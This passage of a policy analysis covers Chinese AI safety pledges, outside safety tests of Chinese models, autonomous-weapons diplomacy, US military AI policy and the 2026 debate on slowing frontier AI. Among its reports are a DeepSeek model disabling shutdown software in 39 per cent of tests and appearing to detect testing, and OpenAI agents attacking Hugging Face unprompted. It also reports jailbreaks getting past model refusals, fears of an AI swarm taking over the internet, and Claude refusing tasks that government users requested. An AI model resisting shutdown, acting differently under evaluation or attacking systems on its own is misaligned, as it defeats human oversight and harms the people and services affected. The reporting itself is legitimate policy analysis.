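The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank that announced the December pledge, assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It rated two high risk, nine medium risk and four lower risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported. CAICT also found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. For 2026, it invited companies to register for new tests and promised to publicise the results,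 but a company that expected to do badly could choose not to register.

The government may know more than the public does. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor quoted by ChinAI, says China's regulation of frontier AI does not require regular attack testing and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government".

Companies' failure to disclose test results is therefore well documented, but any failure to test is not. Not publishing results may not even breach the Chinese pledge, which calls for companies to inform the public of potential risks but does not require them to publish test results. For most models, whether companies kept their promise to test before release should be treated as unknown.

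### What outside testers found

Outside tests can show whether a model's safeguards work, even if its developer publishes nothing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that they lagged behind American models in security and performance. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

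CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). The model scored 32.2 per cent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). However, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block offensive cyber operations and that it did not refuse to help with them. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the model completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, after the testers had given it initial access.

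A low capability score may only mean that the developer has not yet built anything very dangerous, so it is not evidence of compliance. The gap with the American frontier is also not large. CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A Chinese developer with poor safeguards could therefore have a model as capable as today's American ones within a year.

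A US government agency has an interest in finding fault with Chinese products, but Concordia AI, which is partly based in Beijing, has reported a similar pattern. An early edition of its risk monitor, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, rated the GPT and Claude model families as consistently low-risk for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Risk in the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families spiked early and later declined.

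In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but protection against loss of control had stagnated. In July, after launching a new version of its monitor, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the monitor may explain part of the rise.

In October Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety firm, publicly tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a leading Chinese model, and found that it behaved better than earlier versions in several tests, including one involving blackmail. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model still disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 per cent of tests when warned of an imminent shutdown. That fell to 2 per cent when it was told explicitly to allow the shutdown. The firm said it had received no money or special access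 from DeepSeek. It also warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

### What open-weight release does to safeguards

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, ban users and correct faults after launch. Once it releases the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy where the company can't monitor it. They can leave out any external filters and retrain the model so that it stops refusing, and the company can't recall the copies. A safety test before release therefore doesn't measure how the model behaves after someone has modified it.

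In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). This is evidence of misuse, but it does not show how many of the attacks would have failed without an open-weight model.

Neither pledge forbids open-weight release, and Western developers such as Meta and Mistral have also released open-weight models. Open release has safety benefits too. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the state-run Global Times (*Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*) that outsiders can examine open-weight models more closely than closed ones. However, Fangcun's own tests of DeepSeek used DeepSeek's public online interface, and researchers can test closed models the same way.

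Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives responded in November 2026 with a report on Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already used these models widely because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and that this use was often hard to track. The report's first recommendation is to build an American alternative, and it also recommends sharing information on threats. An American alternative would reduce dependence on China, but if it were also open-weight, its developers would lose control of their safeguards in the same way.

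### Changes in late 2026

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights until 28 August. The company said the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed more testing and stronger controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners had access to it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

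The company came close to meeting the Seoul commitments by identifying a dangerous ability, publicly disclosing it and delaying the release. It was also unusually specific about the danger. Citing the company's documentation, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning security flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for its predecessor. On a test of finding flaws, it slightly outscored two leading American models.

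A two-week delay has limited value, though. It gives defenders time to repair flaws, and Z.ai did alert organisations to vulnerabilities before the release, but afterwards attackers can use the model indefinitely. A small criminal group would not need a security review, because the licence requires one only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service to others, according to ifeng's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) ("Zhipu open-sources GLM-5.3 weights, focusing on agentic coding and cyber defence").

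Other companies went further that autumn. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing dangerous material from training data should work better for open-weight models than teaching them to refuse, because it leaves less dangerous knowledge for users to unlock. Li calls this approach a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness.

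Excluding the dangerous data may not have removed much of the cyber capability of Moonshot's model. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark. One benchmark can't settle the matter, since a model that is good at finding flaws may help defenders and still be poor at carrying out attacks.

Government pressure probably explains part of the change. In October the Chinese commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. It might also restrict the overseas use of models that it considers "world-leading". Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as strategic assets that it should control. A company that withholds weights because of this pressure is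 responding to the state rather than keeping a safety pledge, although foreigners are still less exposed to misuse. Z.ai's delay came two months before the proposal, so it is better evidence that a company will restrain itself. Concordia AI does not expect the export controls to end open-weight releases.

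## Military AI and autonomous weapons

China's AI rules and its companies' safety pledges mainly concern civilian products. The norms for armies come from diplomacy, and governments have argued for years over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. A drone whose pilot chooses every target is not autonomous. An autonomous weapon works from sensor data and a stored description of its targets. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who launches it may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

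The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so an army that uses them has to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. Governments disagree about whether machines that choose targets need additional rules, and whether those rules should be binding.

### Talks in Geneva and votes in New York

The main talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. China and the United States both belong to it. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

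A group of government experts had agreed on elements that new rules on autonomous weapons might contain. At a review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, wanted to open negotiations on those rules. The conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

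Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker result of the UN talks. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) also names Israel among the opponents of binding rules. Neither article names China, but this is weak evidence that China wanted a treaty, because a government in a consensus body can stay quiet while others object.

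The UN General Assembly passes resolutions by majority vote, but they are not binding. In November 2023 its disarmament committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. China abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. A second resolution, in 2024, received 166 votes. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that it set up consultations but not treaty negotiations, because a few governments, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed negotiations. American resistance to a treaty therefore began before Trump returned to office. In October 2026, 163 countries called for negotiations.

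Governments have also held three summits on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, and each produced a voluntary text. At the first summit the United States launched its own Political Declaration, which asks governments to have senior officials oversee high-risk military uses of AI, to test systems thoroughly and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration.

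In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own account of the meeting.

The table compares the two countries' positions. The UN's published summaries list only the countries that voted against a text or abstained, so a country not listed either voted in favour or did not vote.

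| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hague summit call to action, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Did not endorse | Launched it |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, November 2023 | Abstained | In favour or not voting |
| Seoul summit blueprint, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Affirmed | Affirmed |
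| UN vote on AI in the military domain, 2025 | In favour or not voting | Against |
| UN vote on AI in nuclear command systems, 2025 | Did not vote against | Against |
| A Coruña summit text, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Did not block | Did not block |

Until the end of 2024, the United States endorsed more of these texts than China did. In 2025, under a new administration, it opposed two that China did not. Britain and France joined it in voting against the text on nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. All three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control, so the vote does not prove that the United States wants machines to make nuclear decisions.

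China's refusals to endorse voluntary texts help other governments argue against limiting their own military AI, although the refusals are not breaches. At A Coruña, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the text. The Netherlands was one of them, but its defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while Russia and China moved quickly.

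### What China would ban

In 2018 China's delegation in Geneva said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. A Chinese working paper of 2022 explained which weapons it had in mind. It divided autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes in or controls any part of its task.
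- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Suppose an army launches a small armed drone that circles an area, compares its camera images with stored images of tanks, and dives at the first match. The drone is lethal, and no human approves the strike. But the operator can call it back, it attacks only what it classifies as tanks, and its software doesn't change during the flight. It has only two of the five characteristics, so China could call it acceptable. China could still do so if the army removed the recall function, because the drone would then have only three.

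A weapon with all five characteristics would be almost useless to an army, which could neither aim nor stop it. It would also already be illegal, because the laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks. A treaty based on this definition would therefore require China to give up very little.

China's position has somewhat more substance than this suggests. In its working paper, China did not present the five characteristics as a complete list, and it also required acceptable weapons to remain under human control at all times. Read strictly, that requirement could rule out the drone over the valley. But China did not say in the paper whether being able to recall a weapon counts as control. If it does, many existing weapons would meet the requirement.

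According to AI Safety in China, China's November 2025 arms control white paper called for keeping weapons under human control, avoiding an AI arms race and making decisions on global governance by consensus. The paper did not settle the definition of autonomous weapons, and deciding by consensus would give China a veto over any stricter definition.

### What outsiders know about Chinese weapons

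Official documents leave little doubt that the Chinese military is moving towards greater use of AI. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe adopting AI throughout the armed forces as a central aim of their modernisation.

Procurement notices show what the army tries to buy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020, mostly for intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment would need repair, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in autonomous vehicles. The centre found more than 2,800 notices of AI-related contract awards for 2023 and 2024. The two studies used different methods, so the difference between these counts does not measure growth. Reuters reported in 2025 on a tender for AI-powered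 robot dogs that would scout in packs, and on a military vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco that used DeepSeek's AI.

American officials have made stronger claims. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, said Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. Such advertisements are weak evidence of what the drones can do, because manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate.

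Together these sources establish that China is investing heavily in autonomy. They do not show that its army has fielded a weapon that attacks people without human approval, but they cannot rule it out, because secret contracts do not appear in public notices. There is also some public caution in China. In July 2025 the *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, printed a warning that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately and a call for research into the law and ethics of using them.

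### Why human control is hard to verify

Inspectors can count missiles and measure uranium, but whether a drone waits for a human to approve its strike may depend on one software setting. An army could show inspectors the drone with the approval step switched on, then switch it off before a battle. Inspectors could try to prevent this by examining the software regularly, but no army wants a rival to see how its weapons recognise targets.

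Evidence from a battle may not help much. Anews notes that public information often doesn't show how far humans were involved in a particular attack. A wrecked drone might contain records of any human approval, if someone recovered it and could read them.

Humans can also approve strikes too quickly to review them properly. An officer who has to approve 100 targets in an hour has 36 seconds for each, which may be enough to glance at a screen but not to check whether a building is a barracks or a school. Any army that worked this way, China's or another country's, could still truthfully report that a human had approved every strike.

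The nuclear statement has the same weakness, and it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the computers that detect incoming missiles or recommend a response. A president who has ten minutes to react to a false warning from an AI system would still be making the decision himself. Both sides also gave up little by agreeing to the statement, since leaders have obvious reasons to want personal control of nuclear weapons. No breach by either country is known, but outsiders cannot check, so compliance should count as unknown for both.

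### What the American directive requires

The main American limit is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must stay within the time and area its operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further instructions from the operator.

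The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three to approve them again before troops receive them. The drone over the valley would need both approvals, although China could call it acceptable without any review. A gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship would be exempt if an operator supervised it. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

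The Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy also does not ban such weapons or require a human to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the 2012 version, and the 2023 revision kept the same basic rule. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clarifying that rule in the revision. Senior officials can waive the review for "urgent military need", according to Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic. The United States has thus adopted a demanding procedure but has not promised to forgo any particular kind of autonomous weapon.

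### Loosening in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version seems to be public. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he complained that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption while America's competitors used autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

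This is close to the China argument, although Trump named no country. The memorandum offers no evidence for this claim about how rivals use their weapons, which is what outsiders find hardest to check. Trump told agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to keep it controllable and hold commanders accountable. He did not conclude that America should abandon human oversight.

The same memorandum revoked Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with "associated guidance". That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The ban appears to have lapsed unless the classified annex or later guidance restored it. American law still includes a separate declaration by Congress that nuclear weapons should be used only through deliberate human action.

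Pentagon planners made the argument about rivals more directly in April, in an unannounced revision of the rules for choosing targets. They wrote that adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* adds that they also cited the speed of future warfare and acknowledged "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This response describes current practice, not the future systems the planners were writing about.

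Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. The Pentagon wants it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, and its organisers wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass the legislation they wanted. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a mission built around cheap, mass-produced drones that can defeat expensive weapons, a rationale that would apply against any enemy. An earlier programme, Replicator, explicitly targeted China. The Biden administration launched it in 2023 to offset the size of China's forces with thousands of autonomous systems. Biden's officials said Replicator would comply with Directive 3000.09, so they did not treat Chinese competition as a reason to drop the review it requires.

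### AI companies change their policies

Four leading American AI developers have relaxed limits on military work since the beginning of 2024, and they gave different reasons.

OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. It said the change was meant to make its rules clearer and to allow helpful work, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon, and did not mention China. But the announcement that December of its agreement to work with the arms maker Anduril on defence against drones referred to a race between the United States and China.

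Meta cited competition with China when it opened its Llama models to American national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024, making an exception to its general ban on military uses. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that it was in democracies' interest for American open models to beat those from China and elsewhere. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military use despite the ban.

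In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. They did not name China, but most readers would have thought of it first.

Anthropic made a narrower change in June 2024, allowing selected government agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis while keeping its restrictions on designing or using weapons. It justified the change by arguing that such analysis could do good, for instance by giving early warning of military action.

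Meta explicitly gave China as a reason for relaxing its limits, Google implied it, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention it in their first explanations. None of the four said it was acting because the Chinese army had broken a norm. When they mentioned China, they were worried about falling behind it. However, companies do not always state all their reasons. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and a company that expects such a contract has a motive to change its policy whatever China does.

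### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic continued to prohibit the military from using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei wrote in February that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to control them. He also strongly supported using AI to defend democracies against autocratic rivals. His reason for limiting autonomous weapons does not depend on Chinese conduct, because an unreliable model would misidentify targets whether or not China had a similar weapon.

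Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told CBS News that the military had to prepare for what China was doing and would not promise a company in writing to leave itself unable to defend the country. But his larger complaint, which does not depend on China, was that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate.

According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude after the talks failed, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. That label is meant to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company on the wider restrictions, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1.

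MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Anthropic had trained some of its restrictions into Claude, which had refused tasks that government users requested. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that it did not fit an American company that openly built safety limits into its product.

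Anthropic lost Pentagon business by refusing but could not prevent the military from using AI in weapons, because other companies were willing to supply it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown, so Anthropic was replaced by an American competitor rather than a Chinese one.

OpenAI also said it had ruled out directing autonomous weapons. Its contract forbids this where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. OpenAI says later changes to the policy will not weaken this limit. But the 2023 directive does not require a human to approve each strike, so the clause may forbid less than the company's public description suggests. OpenAI's other safeguard is to run its models on remote servers, not inside the weapons.

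Trump's June memorandum made a refusal like Anthropic's riskier for other suppliers. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. The Council on Foreign Relations says this provision is widely seen as a response to Anthropic.

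## China in the debate over slowing frontier AI

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how the military could use existing models. A wider dispute in 2026 was about how fast companies should build more capable ones. In that dispute, American politicians and executives have used the China argument more bluntly than in any of the biotechnology cases.

### From a Chinese plan to American lobbying

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch, according to Transformer's *How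 Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, argued against regulation by warning the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. He was testifying after a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote in its 2021 report that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. None of these proposals required weaker safety rules. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

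In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Schmidt opposed the pause because he thought it would simply benefit China. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was China achieving global dominance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls an objection unrelated to China. A pause made little sense to him in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous AI would behave, so nobody could have used the time well.

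Lobbyists then used the argument against state laws. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. A website financed by Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the Meta-funded American Edge Project ran advertisements about the race with China, and the project's chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration that year, including in its case for looser copyright rules on training data. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

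The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the ban never became law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that supporters warned the United States would lose the race to China without the ban.

This record shows that companies used the argument often and for many purposes, but it is weaker evidence that the argument worked. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of their use. A company can believe what it says about China even if it profits from saying it.

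The same premise has supported opposite policies. Biden's officials concluded that they should keep advanced chips from China, while David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Sacks also praised Trump for revoking Biden's executive order on AI, which he said had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". The order had mostly called for developers to test their models and share the results.

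### Pause pledges and their withdrawal

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety framework, dropping its promise to halt development if safeguards proved inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

That condition does not depend on China. Anthropic's closest competitors were OpenAI and Google, and either could have kept it from pausing even if every Chinese laboratory had closed. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

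By summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns for strict action on AI risk, so its reviewers were unlikely to be lenient, but the companies' own documents record the changes.

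In June, two senior figures at Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. In *AI race nears dangerous tipping point as Anthropic calls for global pause*, the Hong Kong columnist Francis Fong took this as a call for a worldwide freeze, and pointed out that the company had quietly withdrawn its own pledge to halt and was preparing to go public. The two positions are compatible, since a promise to stop alone would put Anthropic at a much greater disadvantage than a promise to stop with everyone else, but they made the company easy to criticize.

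### Amodei's change of mind

In January 2026, Dario Amodei thought slowing AI was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* ("Dario Amodei calls for slowing AI development (full text)") (Puel, 2026) contrasts this view with the essay Amodei published on 12 September, at the end of a week in which Anthropic employees had warned that AI might lead to human extinction.

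In that essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought that even an extra year or two of research on keeping AI under control could greatly reduce the danger.

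Neither reason was a change in Chinese conduct. Amodei had become more worried about what would happen if nobody slowed down, and this partly outweighed his worry about losing ground to China. He therefore treats Chinese competition as one risk to weigh against others, which limits how far America should slow down but does not rule out a slowdown.

He still gave China a large place in the plan. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model. According to Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* ("China rejects calls to slow AI development"), he warned that Beijing might gain "geopolitical dominance" if the United States limited its AI and China did not observe the same limits. The day after the essay appeared, he told CBS News that his toughest dilemma was what to do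 if China chose not to slow down.

Amodei also proposed four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that one of the higher levels, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, would be very hard to check. Amodei's model was the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which capped missiles that satellites could count, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

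The newspaper also sees a tension between asking America to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. The two aims can be compatible, since America could delay for longer without losing its lead if chip controls held China back. But the controls also make China less likely to agree, because Beijing already regards them as an attempt to keep China behind.

### Trump, Johnson and Bessent

Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry should pace frontier AI development, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". President Trump rejected the idea on 13 September. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears and said that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) ("The 'AI cold war'").

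Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought that AI laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important, according to Reuters reports relayed by Qi.

Johnson was answering a stronger proposal than Amodei had made. Amodei had written that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training or technical progress. A moratorium might well give China the lead, but that is not an argument against letting evaluators into American companies. Competition with China doesn't support Johnson's second claim either, because companies under pressure to win a race are, if anything, less likely to regulate themselves well.

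The Trump administration accepted part of the plan anyway. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Amodei later said it advocated steps similar to embedding evaluators. The administration objected mainly to limits on speed and binding rules.

Congress may take a different view from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers after winning them in the November elections. Their leaders have joined calls for an AI law, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to show little enthusiasm for one.

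### Beijing's first answers

On 14 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. Guo answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI and serve no one's interest, and he called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development. The question was about China as a threat, and Forbes BiH notes that Guo did not directly address the proposal to slow down. Many headlines nonetheless treated his answer as a rejection of it.

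State media were harsher, with China Daily calling Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Global Times compared it to a Cold War playbook in which America would first choke Chinese development to widen the gap, then offer Beijing conditional talks on slowing down. The Global Times comparison is unfair to Amodei's stated motives, but it recognisably describes the order in which he wanted things to happen.

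Global Times set out the charge of self-interest in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. One Chinese analyst suggested that a slowdown would let the company present weaker growth as responsible leadership. Anthropic had also bought enormous amounts of computing power, including through a $45 billion deal with the data centre company Nscale, and had not slowed its own work. Another analyst expected audits and safety tests to burden small competitors more than large ones. David Sacks made much the same accusation from Washington, calling the proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that protect it from competitors.

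Some of this is persuasive, because fixed costs burden small companies more, and in September Anthropic's spending was hard to reconcile with its advice. But a company with a financial interest in a warning can still be right about the danger. Chinese developers have interests too, since they are behind the American leaders and are winning customers with cheap open-weight models, which strict safety rules might make harder to release.

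China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay the same weekend in a journal run by the internet regulator. He acknowledged the risks of advanced AI but complained that some countries used national security as a pretext for denying others technology, according to The Insider, which relayed a Washington Post report. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, said on the Trivium China Podcast that she thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

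### Chinese warnings about loss of control

Senior Chinese leaders have talked for some time about the risk of losing control of AI. In June 2026, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that the consequences could be serious if governance failed to keep up with the technology, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. In Shanghai the following month, Xi Jinping called for constantly improved measures "to forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems.

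Some Chinese scientists go much further. Yi Zeng, the Beijing researcher who helped grade companies for the Future of Life Institute, signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause. He has told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people, and called for attention to existential risks. Both men are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association.

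These statements come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. It collected the statements to show that China might cooperate, so the collection leaves out Chinese scientists who disagree. None of the quoted officials proposed slowing Chinese AI. They called for governance, monitoring and a larger role for the United Nations, all of which China could support while its companies worked at full speed. The scientists' warnings are better evidence that someone in China can publicly argue for a pause and keep a prominent position.

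### Anthropic's delay and the Hong Kong forum

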